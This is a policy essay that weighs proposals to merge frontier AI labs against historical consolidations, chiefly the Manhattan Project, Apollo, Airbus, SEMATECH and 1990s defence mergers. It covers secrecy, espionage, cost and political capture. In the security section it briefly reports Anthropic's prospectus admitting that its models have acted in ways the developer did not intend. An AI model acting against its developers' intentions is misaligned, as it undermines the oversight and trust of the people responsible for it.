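# What past mergers of strategic industries suggest about merging AI labs

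## What merging AI labs would mean, and how to compare it with the past

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known Western examples, and they compete for customers, researchers and computer chips. Some writers on AI policy would replace that competition with a single project, in which one organisation would do all leading AI development in a country or alliance. Others want something looser, such as a shared research body. These are all forms of consolidation, which means bringing the work of several independent organisations under one owner, one authority or one joint body.

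The historical cases that people on both sides of the argument cite most are the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon; Airbus, the European aircraft maker; SEMATECH, a research body that American chip makers set up in 1987; and the mergers among American defence firms in the 1990s. The Manhattan Project gets the most attention. Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach advanced AI first. A few months later the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

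### What a frontier lab owns

A lab's main product is a set of model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) contrasts such digital products with the fissile material and test explosions that inspectors of nuclear programmes can track. A merged lab would hold all its predecessors' weights but might not gain much, because there is no simple way to combine two separately trained models into a better one. It would probably keep the stronger model and retire the other, or train a successor to both.

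Compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run models) looks easier to pool, but labs rent much of it. Anthropic filed for a public share sale in October 2026, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts its long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Some of its suppliers are also investors, and at least one is a rival. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the deal with SpaceXAI, which makes the competing Grok models, at up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. A merged lab would inherit leases like these and would have to keep serving the customers who already use the machines. It could combine two labs' chips for one giant training run only to the extent that it took capacity away from other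 users.

Research methods are easier to share. Each lab knows which data to use, how to set up a long training run and which promising ideas failed, and a merger would open all of this to everyone inside. But part of that knowledge is in researchers' heads, and they can leave. According to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, *The Economist* counted 29 new research labs in two years, which together raised $23 billion. Former senior staff of OpenAI founded two of the most prominent. Researchers who disliked a merged organisation could join or start another lab, unless the law stopped them.

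More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports, and the five largest accounted for about a quarter of revenue. Most customers pay by use, so they could leave if a merged lab served them badly and an alternative existed. A project that stopped selling to the public would lose this income and need a government to replace it.

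A voluntary merger would also need the consent of whoever controls each lab, and it is not always obvious who that is. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, describes a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company and can elect a majority of its board. A separate company owned by the seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders.

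### The case for merging

The argument for merging has three parts. First, competing labs have a reason to skimp on safety, and a single project would have no Western competitor. Second, having several labs gives thieves more targets, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that Chinese intelligence has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier lab already. Third, pooling compute would let one organisation train larger models sooner, which could lengthen the lead over China and leave time to slow down when the work becomes dangerous. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage makes the case for one such project that would be highly secure, safe and transparent.

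People disagree about how much of this is true. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which uses "AGI" for AI with human-level general ability, accepts that one project would mean less racing between Western companies. It doubts that the effect would be large, since regulation could also restrain the race and labs sometimes compete to look safer than each other. It also argues that the effects on theft and on the race with China could go either way. Anthropic's conduct provides some support for both sides. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) argues that the company will not slow the pace of frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Yet it delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, and it did so while all its rivals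 were still in business.

### Five forms of consolidation

The historical cases include only one set of mergers in the usual sense of one company buying another. The rest differ a good deal in who gave orders to whom.

| Form | Case | Who pushed | What came together | Did rivals remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State project | Manhattan Project | US government, through the Army | University laboratories, industrial firms and new secret sites | Not in the US; other countries had their own programmes |
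| Many contractors under one agency | Apollo | The president and Congress | Money and direction, at the space agency NASA | Yes: firms stayed separate and bid for contracts |
| Joint company | Airbus | European governments and their aircraft makers | Design, production and sale of airliners | Yes, chiefly in the US |
| Research consortium | SEMATECH | US chip makers, with Defense Department money | Research on how to manufacture chips | Yes: members went on competing in chips |
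| Encouraged mergers | US defence firms, 1990s | Defense Department officials and company heads | Whole companies, with their factories and contracts | Yes, but fewer |

In a state project, the government decides what to build and owns the result, even if private firms do much of the work. For AI, this means the government would control the model weights and choose the next training run. When an agency hires many contractors, it also sets the goal, but the firms keep their owners and staff and can work for other customers. Usually a prime contractor holds the main government contract and hires subcontractors.

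A joint company takes over one line of business from several parent companies, which may still compete in everything else. A research consortium combines less, since rival firms share some research but still compete in products. AI labs could, for instance, share methods for testing dangerous models while keeping their weights and customers to themselves. Encouraged mergers leave ownership private. Officials signal that they want fewer firms, may help with the costs, and let the companies choose their partners.

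A project's secrecy can vary independently of its form. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both very large government programmes, but an essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, contrasts them mainly on secrecy: the Army ran the Manhattan Project as a classified programme with one intended use, while Apollo was public, civilian and useful for much besides the Moon. A proposal for "a Manhattan Project for AI" may therefore mean state ownership, secrecy or just a great deal of money, and evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others.

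### Four questions for every case

**Security.** Accidents and theft by adversaries need separate answers, because a measure against one can worsen the other. For example, secrecy that keeps a design from spies also keeps it from outside engineers who would have spotted a flaw.

Good evidence on theft would be trial records, opened archives, or an adversary's copy that appeared too soon for independent work. A record with no known thefts is weaker evidence, because a successful theft may never be discovered. The number of people and sites that held the secret also matters. Forethought points out that some openings for attack, such as separate security systems, multiply with the number of projects, while others, such as staff and buildings, grow with total size. One very large project could offer a thief more openings than several small ones, and it would be a more attractive target. People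 matter as much as computer systems. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that in October 2026 OpenAI discovered an alleged spy, whom the FBI then arrested. The allegation concerns a Saudi national, so China is not the only country to consider.

Evidence of accidents, such as deaths, radiation releases and lost spacecraft, is more often public. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that acts in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic lists that danger first among the 88 risk factors in its prospectus, as Mint notes, and admits that its models have already behaved this way.

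**Cost.** Total public and private spending should be compared with the original estimate and with a reasonable guess at what separate efforts would have cost. Even that total depends on what is counted. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of US output in its peak year, about $122 billion at today's scale, and Apollo at around 0.8%. The Lawfare essay gives about 0.4% a year for both. Epoch AI counts all of NASA's funding at the peak, which may explain much of the difference. Private spending is now in the same range. About half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or roughly $100 billion a year for one lab, although this pays for serving customers as well as for research.

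Three economic terms help in judging a claimed saving:

- Duplication is paying twice for the same work, as when two labs each fund a training run and end up with nearly identical models. From outside it can look just like parallel development, which is the pursuit of several technical routes to one goal because nobody knows which will work. A manager who cuts the first may cut the second by mistake.
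- Monopsony is a market with one dominant buyer, who can hold prices down even when sellers are few. A government that is the only customer for heavy bombers has this power. Anthropic's thousands of large customers do not.
- A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee, so the buyer bears overruns. If a job priced at $100 million ends up costing $120 million, the government pays the $120 million and the fee.

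Two firms that merge may close a spare factory and report lower costs, but their customers share in the savings only if prices fall too.

**Innovation.** The easiest thing to measure is how quickly an organisation reached its stated goal, but this measure favours mergers, because a large organisation with one target can often hit it. A fuller test would include how many designs people tried, what the organisation produced after reaching the goal, and whether newcomers could still enter the field. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues from earlier waves of technology that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a nation competitive. To settle that claim, we would need to look at the years after the merged organisation's first success.

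Spillovers complicate the count. A spillover is a benefit from one organisation's research that others get without paying for it. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include rival labs that train their own models on the answers of Anthropic's models. Such rivals pay for the answers but not for the research behind them. Consolidation can encourage research by keeping such benefits in-house, but it can also leave outsiders with less to learn from.

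**Political capture** occurs when an organisation shapes the decisions of the officials meant to direct or regulate it. Evidence of it could include a programme that survived because of the jobs it brought to legislators' districts, an overseer who depended on the organisation for all technical advice, or officials who wrote rules to suit a future employer. Size and lobbying are weaker evidence and do not prove capture. The comparison also needs a baseline, because separate companies and rich individuals seek influence too. Hashim and Irwin describe a political fund set up to discourage AI regulation, which began with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. By October 2026 it was struggling, and funds that favour AI safety rules had become a major force against it.

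Forethought's worry about a single project is broader than this kind of capture. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Officials and the project could then each use the other for their own ends. Forethought tentatively concludes that this concentration of power makes centralising a bad idea on balance.

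### The trouble with arguing from five cases

Five cases are a small sample, and nobody chose them at random. Vermeer says he chose the cases in his own study (nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering) mainly because influential people were already borrowing from them for AI, and also because they differ from each other. Merger cases come to notice in much the same way. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which argues for a partnership of countries outside the US and China, cites Airbus and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as precedents. Both are famous because they lasted. Policy papers seldom mention state-backed mergers that quietly produced nothing, so someone who knows only the famous cases will probably overestimate the odds of success. Critics are selective too, and tend to cite the defence mergers. Including less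 famous examples, such as the 1968 merger that gave Britain a single national computer company, partly corrects for this.

We also cannot observe what would have happened without a merger, such as when the United States would have built the bomb if it had run three separate projects in the 1940s. The closest comparisons are with foreign rivals of the same period and with the same industry before and after it consolidated, but neither is very close. Foreign rivals, for example, had different budgets and fought different wars.

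Other large changes happened at the same time as consolidation. The Manhattan Project had wartime money and secrecy, and staff who believed they were racing Hitler, any of which might explain its speed. American defence firms merged while the Pentagon was cutting its orders, so a lost factory or a higher unit price may be due more to the cuts than to the mergers. Each of the five forms has just one case here, so the effect of the form is hard to separate from the effects of the decade and the technology. A good result at Airbus could come from the joint company, state loans, or something particular to airliners.

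Documents can partly solve this problem. If a memo showed that an official cancelled a second design because the merged firm no longer needed two, it would be strong evidence that consolidation caused the loss of that design, even if nobody could say what the design would have become.

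## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1946

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, with British and Canadian help, and handed it to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission at the end of 1946. The research began on a much smaller scale. In 1939 the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany was probably looking into one. Roosevelt appointed a committee, and its first outlay, in February 1940, was $6,000. Most of the research then took place in university laboratories with money from private foundations, as Gosling (2010) describes in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy.

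### From university laboratories to an Army command

In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, a science administrator, persuaded Roosevelt to create a national committee for war research, which took over the uranium work. For security, Bush stopped scientists from publishing on uranium and kept foreign-born scientists off the committee, although refugees such as Szilard and Enrico Fermi knew the subject as well as anyone. The work still seemed unlikely to produce a weapon in time for the war, but in July 1941 a report from Britain's MAUD Committee changed Bush's mind. The committee had calculated that about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would make a bomb, and that the bomb could be ready in roughly two years.

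Consolidation then came in stages. Early in 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the research on nuclear reactors, gathered it in Chicago and brought in Fermi's group from New York and Glenn Seaborg's from Berkeley. By May the leaders wanted to build factories as well as run experiments, so Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over construction. The Army got about 60% of the proposed 1943 budget, or $54 million, and Bush's organisation kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. According to Gosling, the scientists went at this point from running the effort to supporting a construction project.

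Putting the Army in charge in the summer of 1942 did not speed up the project at first. The first commander, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a good site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted to buy immediately, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between them. In September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days Groves had secured the site and a higher priority for scarce materials. At least some of the credit that people give to centralisation here therefore belongs to Groves himself and to his backing in the White House.

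Groves relied on separate organisations to do the work and did not try to merge them. DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, Union Carbide operated one uranium plant, and Tennessee Eastman operated another that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed and built. General Electric, Westinghouse and Allis-Chalmers supplied equipment. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. The government owned the plants and everything they made, but the firms kept their owners, managers and other customers. DuPont took the plutonium job reluctantly. Its managers warned Groves that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work, but they eventually accepted a cost-plus contract with a fee of one dollar.

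### Several routes to the same material

A bomb needed a material in which splitting one atom would quickly cause others to split. The physicists had two candidates, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so a factory had to sort the atoms by a weight difference of about 1%. Plutonium is easier to separate because it is a different element, but it first had to be made in a reactor, and no working reactor existed until late 1942.

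For the uranium, the project considered four main methods:

- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through barriers with millions of tiny holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, and the plant repeats the step over and over.
- Electromagnetic separation sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter ones more.
- A centrifuge spins the gas, so that the heavier molecules move outward.
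- Thermal diffusion puts a liquid uranium compound between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter molecules gather near the hot wall and rise.

The best-informed people disagreed about which method would work, and they were often wrong. The MAUD Committee favoured gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other three methods and plutonium. Much of the early American money for separation went to the centrifuge. In autumn 1942 the committee of scientists overseeing the research considered relying entirely on the electromagnetic method, until James Conant, Bush's deputy, talked them out of it. Weeks later a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could ever make enough material to matter. If the project had followed any one of these recommendations alone, it would probably not have produced a uranium bomb by August 1945.

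The committee was not neutral, either, because its members included Ernest Lawrence, who was developing the electromagnetic method, and Compton and Harold Urey, who directed work on other methods. Lawrence kept lobbying Groves for larger electromagnetic plants throughout 1943 and 1944, and usually got them. Rival technical camps still compete for funds inside a single project, but outsiders can no longer see the competition.

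Conant gave the clearest reason for pursuing several methods at once. In May 1942 he wrote to Bush that unforeseen delays might make the time each method needed differ by six months or a year, so if they dropped some, they might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the letter. The project's managers were also unsure how much material they would need. When Groves asked the Chicago scientists about the accuracy of their estimate for one bomb, they replied that it was right to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

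Groves did drop one method, the centrifuge, in November 1942, because Westinghouse's model vibrated so badly that its parts kept failing. The decision was reasonable given the wartime deadline, but it was a poor guide to the best technology, since centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium. The project went ahead with gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the reactor route, and its leaders decided to skip pilot plants and build at full size.

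The shortcut caused trouble. Rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the magnets of the first electromagnetic unit at Oak Ridge, and Groves shut it down in December 1943. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Meanwhile, workers were building the enormous gaseous diffusion plant before anyone knew how to make the barrier it needed.

### The crisis of summer 1944

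Los Alamos also worked on several bomb designs at once. Its main design was a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another to form a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction, which looked easy to build. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, also kept a small group working on implosion, in which explosives all around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. This looked hard because the squeeze had to be almost perfectly even from every side. A still smaller group studied a hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer did not expect to be ready during the war.

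Until 1944, the laboratory had only specks of plutonium from a particle accelerator in Berkeley. In April it received the first samples from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge, whose atoms split spontaneously about five times as often. The cause was plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium stays in a reactor long enough to absorb extra neutrons. Seaborg had warned of this. In a gun-type bomb, stray neutrons from the splitting atoms would start the chain reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. The physicists kept measuring until July, hoping for a better result, but gave up on the plutonium gun on 17 July.

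The project was then in serious trouble with both plutonium and uranium. It would soon have plutonium from Hanford but had no bomb that could use it. Its gun design would work with uranium, but it had no plant that could make enough enriched uranium. In August Groves gave the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall, a new timetable. According to a Department of Energy page on the crisis, he promised one uranium bomb by 1 August 1945 and one or two more by the end of that year. The project could have a bomb sooner only if implosion worked.

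Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in about two weeks. Robert Bacher led a new division for the physics of implosion and the design of the device, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led another for the explosives. The uranium gun now needed only engineering, so Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory's resources to implosion. The new measurements might be wrong, so he told Groves he would wind down work on the plutonium gun in a way that would let them restart it at any time in the following month, with no more than a month lost.

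Implosion was available as an alternative because people had been working on it for over a year, though it had received little attention. Seth Neddermeyer had started the experiments but could not get the compression even. Late in 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that much faster compression would help make it even and would need less material. As a result, Kistiakowsky was already working on the problem when the gun design failed. If Groves had cut implosion in 1943 as a wasteful second design, the plutonium from Hanford would probably have had no use in the war.

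Thermal diffusion rescued the uranium side, although the government's uranium committee had decided in 1940 that it was not worth pursuing, and Bush and Conant had later judged it too slow. The physicist Philip Abelson kept working on it for the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project. In spring 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that a thermal diffusion plant could enrich uranium slightly and pass it to the other plants, which would then have less enriching to do.

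Groves sent a team to see Abelson's plant, then hired a contractor to build one about twenty times the size at Oak Ridge and start it up within ninety days. The new plant began producing early in 1945. By April, uranium was going from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion and then to the electromagnetic machines for the last stage. These methods had competed for money for two years. They could be combined into one process because they all took in and put out the same substance.

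The designers settled the design of the uranium gun bomb in February 1945 and were confident enough not to test it, according to the department's page *Final Bomb Design*. They settled the implosion design around the same time, but it was so new that Oppenheimer asked for a full test, and Groves reluctantly agreed to use the plutonium. The test succeeded on 16 July. The Army Air Forces dropped the uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August.

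Lenfle concludes that parallel development needs a powerful central management, because somebody has to see all the routes to stop, combine or add to them. The events of summer 1944 support this fairly well. Separate laboratories with separate budgets would have had little reason to supply one another or to give up their staff to a rival design. But the same episode also supports critics of centralisation. The central managers had rejected thermal diffusion, and it survived because another branch of the armed forces had its own money and disagreed with them. A fully unified project might well have closed Abelson's laboratory.

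### What it cost and who checked

The project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, against an original estimate of roughly $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Both figures are in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), which converts the total to $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Adjusted for consumer prices, that is around $34 billion in 2026 dollars. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) instead uses an index based on the cost of production-line labour and gets about $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

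In its peak year, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American economic output and 1% of federal spending. Apollo's peak share of output was the same, according to the Congressional Research Service, but Apollo lasted fourteen years instead of five and cost more than four times as much in total. Apollo also took a larger share of federal spending, 2.2%, because the federal budget was a smaller share of the economy than it had been during the war.

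Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides up the spending to the end of 1945, a total of $1.89 billion:

| Work | Site | Main contractor | Cost in dollars of the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Oak Ridge | Union Carbide | $512 million | 27% |
| Electromagnetic separation | Oak Ridge | Tennessee Eastman | $478 million | 25% |
| Thermal diffusion | Oak Ridge | H. K. Ferguson | $16 million | 1% |
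| Plutonium production | Hanford | DuPont | $390 million | 21% |
| Bomb design | Los Alamos | University of California | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else, including Oak Ridge utilities, raw materials and research | Many | Many | $420 million | 22% |

Some of this spending was insurance. For example, the project spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite worked poorly in the Hanford reactors, but made little use of them during the war. Dividing the total by the number of bombs gives a misleading cost per bomb, since by Wellerstein's figures nearly three-quarters of the money went to building plants, which could keep making material after the war.

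Cost is a strong argument for a single organisation for the factories, but a weak one for the design work. Three separate bomb projects would each have needed a Hanford or an Oak Ridge, which would have been hugely expensive in a country already short of metals and skilled workers. Copper was so scarce that Groves had to borrow almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets. A second Los Alamos, however, would have added perhaps 4% to the total cost.

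Hardly anyone outside the project could judge whether the money was well spent. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In 1943 he persuaded Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, to leave the project alone. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave it what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", without learning much about the work. Gosling counts the secrecy as an advantage because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. Groves could ignore local interests that might have slowed him down, but the officials meant to direct the project depended on him for much of what they knew about it, which is one of the conditions for political capture. Truman got his first full briefing in April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

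### Pooling with Britain and Canada

Britain was ahead in 1941, at least on paper, and Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that autumn. The British hesitated, partly because they thought they had more to give than to gain. Within a year, the Americans were spending far more than Britain could match while under bombardment, and the British asked for the partnership Roosevelt had proposed. By then Bush and Conant saw less need for it. In January 1943 they limited the information Britain would receive to what it could use during the war.

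Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored the exchange of information at Quebec in August 1943. They agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass information to third parties without each other's consent. Churchill also let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain might have after the war. A joint committee with a Canadian member oversaw the arrangement, while Groves kept day-to-day control.

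Many of Britain's leading nuclear scientists then joined the American project. About two dozen went to Los Alamos, where they contributed a good deal to the work on implosion. Canada supplied and refined uranium ore, hosted a laboratory in Montreal that designed reactors, and had a heavy water plant at Trail, British Columbia. Pooling knowledge and resources helped the project, above all through the MAUD Committee's work before any formal agreement. But the terms of sharing depended on bargaining power, which Britain lost as it fell behind, and American law ended most of the sharing in 1946.

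### Secrecy, theft and accidents

Groves's main tool was compartmentalisation, which meant giving each person only the information needed for his or her own job. A worker at Oak Ridge might watch a dial all day without knowing that the machine behind it handled uranium. Something like half a million people passed through the project, and many learned what they had been making from the news about Hiroshima. The sites were also remote. By 1945 about 75,000 people lived in Oak Ridge and 6,000 in Los Alamos, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

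The project's secrecy worked well against the press and Germany. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or uranium, and nearly all complied. Some stories slipped through, including one in the *Cleveland Press* in March 1944 about a secret city in New Mexico, but they did little damage. No evidence has emerged of a German agent inside the project. Stronger evidence that the secrecy held against Germany comes from August 1945, when British officers secretly recorded captured German physicists hearing about Hiroshima, and several at first refused to believe it.

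Against the Soviet Union secrecy failed badly. At least three people at Los Alamos gave Soviet intelligence information about implosion:

- Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came with the British mission and worked on the theory of implosion. In 1945 he gave a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. He confessed in 1950.
- Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was nineteen when he approached Soviet agents in 1944. The FBI questioned him but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned of his role only in the 1990s.
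- David Greenglass, an Army machinist, helped make moulds for the explosives. He passed sketches to the spy ring of his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. The FBI arrested him in 1950.

Fuchs and Hall did not know about each other's spying, so Soviet scientists could check one description against the other. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was close to a copy of the Nagasaki design. In 1951 the congressional committee on atomic energy estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet programme at least eighteen months. The historian David Holloway similarly judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information. This is plausible, because Soviet physicists tested a better design of their own in 1951. Espionage did not save more time partly because the Soviet programme was short of uranium.

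Stricter compartmentalisation might not have stopped the spies at Los Alamos. Groves relaxed the rule most at that site, where Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium at which scientists from different groups heard about each other's work. Groves accepted the colloquium mainly for morale. Open discussion made it easier to learn about the whole bomb, but Fuchs needed to know how implosion worked to do his own job. Better vetting would have helped more in his case. He had been a communist in Germany, and Groves had accepted British assurances about the members of the British mission, including Fuchs.

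Secrecy was also a clue that the project existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

Szilard thought that compartmentalisation had slowed the project by a year or more, because people who each held part of an answer could not put the parts together. Several other scientists in Chicago had similar complaints. Groves thought the rule helped by keeping scientists on their own tasks. Nobody can test Szilard's figure, because there was no open version of the project to compare with, but some evidence supports his view. When Oppenheimer wrote to Groves about thermal diffusion in April 1944, Groves's knowledge of the Navy's work was out of date. Secrecy was only partly to blame, since Bush and Conant had reviewed the method and thought little of it.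 Still, the project might have adopted a cheap and useful process much earlier if the Army and Navy had been talking.

Keeping workers ignorant could also be dangerous. Enriched uranium starts a chain reaction if enough of it sits close together, and the staff storing it at Oak Ridge did not know this. After a visitor from Los Alamos noticed the danger, Oppenheimer sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain it, and insisted that the Army let him tell the engineers enough to make the plant safe. Elsewhere, an explosion at the Navy's thermal diffusion plant in Philadelphia killed two men in September 1944, and two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, died after separate accidents with the same plutonium core in 1945 and 1946. Loose safety rules, rather than compartmentalisation, explain the deaths of Daghlian and Slotin, who both understood the risk.

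### The race with Germany

Many of the scientists joined because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. The fear was reasonable in 1941, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and a large part of the city's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute was working on uranium. But in the first half of 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they kept the research small. Wellerstein stresses that Germany never came near the industrial stage, which mattered more than any gaps in its physics. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the fear of a German crash programme had no basis. If so, the Manhattan Project had no serious rival after mid-1942, and it may have brought nuclear weapons into the world years earlier than necessary.

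The usual reply is that nobody in Washington could have known about the German decision. Roosevelt approved the full project in December 1942, only months after that decision, and the Allies had no reliable source on it. They settled the question only in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured German research papers at Strasbourg. By then the United States had already built most of its big plants.

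This is convincing for 1942 but less so for later years. In January 1944 British intelligence concluded that Germany was doing no large-scale work on a bomb. Groves was unwilling to rely on that conclusion, which is understandable given how thin the evidence was. After Strasbourg there was little reason left for caution, yet the work sped up. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, was the only scientist who left because the German threat had gone, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why.

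The others had several reasons to stay. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the committee overseeing Groves had discussed using the first bomb on the Japanese fleet as early as May 1943. By August 1944, Groves and Marshall thought Germany might well surrender before a bomb was ready. Money was another reason. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office coordinating war production, warned Roosevelt that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. Many workers did not know enough to ask whether the race was real. Some scientists wanted to see whether the bomb would work. In a November 1945 speech quoted in a Los Alamos National Laboratory report, Oppenheimer said, "If you are a scientist you cannot stop such a thing."

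Szilard, who had helped start the project, tried to restrain it. In July 1945 he and about seventy colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan knew the surrender terms and still refused them. They sent it through the Army's chain of command, and Truman did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

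## The atomic monopoly after the war, 1946 to 1977

When the war ended, the Army still ran the Manhattan Project's factories and laboratories, and Congress had to decide who should control them in peacetime. The War Department backed a bill that would have let serving officers run the new atomic agency. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it, and Senator Brien McMahon offered a bill that put civilians in charge. Truman signed a compromise version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946, which made the wartime monopoly permanent.

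### What the Atomic Energy Act did

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (Public Law No. 585) created the Atomic Energy Commission, led by five civilians appointed by the president. It gave the government control over the "production, ownership, and use of fissionable material", so no company could own plutonium or enriched uranium. In section 11, Congress also revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for making such material or for weapons, and promised compensation.

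Private firms stayed on as contractors. According to the *Official History of the USAEC*, the commission's secretary, Roy Snapp, reminded President-elect Eisenhower in a late 1952 briefing that DuPont, General Electric, Union Carbide and Westinghouse were running plants and laboratories for the commission. Snapp added that industry could hardly have a major role of its own unless Congress changed the law.

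The Act made information about atomic energy secret by default, whereas most government information is open until an official classifies it. The Act's category of "restricted data" covered almost everything about making weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone worked it out until the commission released it. These rules came too late to protect what spies had already passed on during the war.

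The same rules shut out Britain and Canada. Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed in 1944 to go on cooperating after the war, but most members of Congress did not know of the agreement. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers decided to build a bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested the result off the coast of Australia in October 1952. The rules delayed Britain's bomb and made it more expensive but did not prevent it, and the alliance paid for much of the same work twice. Congress loosened the rules in 1958, after Britain had also tested hydrogen bombs.

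The Act set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. The committee's influence grew quickly after the Soviet bomb test of 1949.

### Why the government founded a second weapons laboratory

At first the commission had only Los Alamos to design the nuclear parts of its weapons. After the Soviet test, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission explosion triggers hydrogen fusion that releases much more energy. The commission's main group of scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, opposed it on technical and moral grounds. Lawrence took his case to congressmen and generals, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Ernest Lawrence in the Cold War*. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of these years, describes a "military-Congressional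 alliance" in favour of the weapon. Truman approved the work in January 1950.

Los Alamos had been studying fusion since the war. *The Super, The System, and Its Critical Problems*, part of a history of the project, notes that nearly all of this effort went to one design, the "Classical Super", until 1951. By then calculations suggested that it would not work. The design's chief advocate was Teller, who became the chief advocate of competition, so this is a weaker example of a monopoly stuck on one idea than it looks. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better approach, which was to use a fission bomb's radiation to compress the fusion fuel before it ignited.

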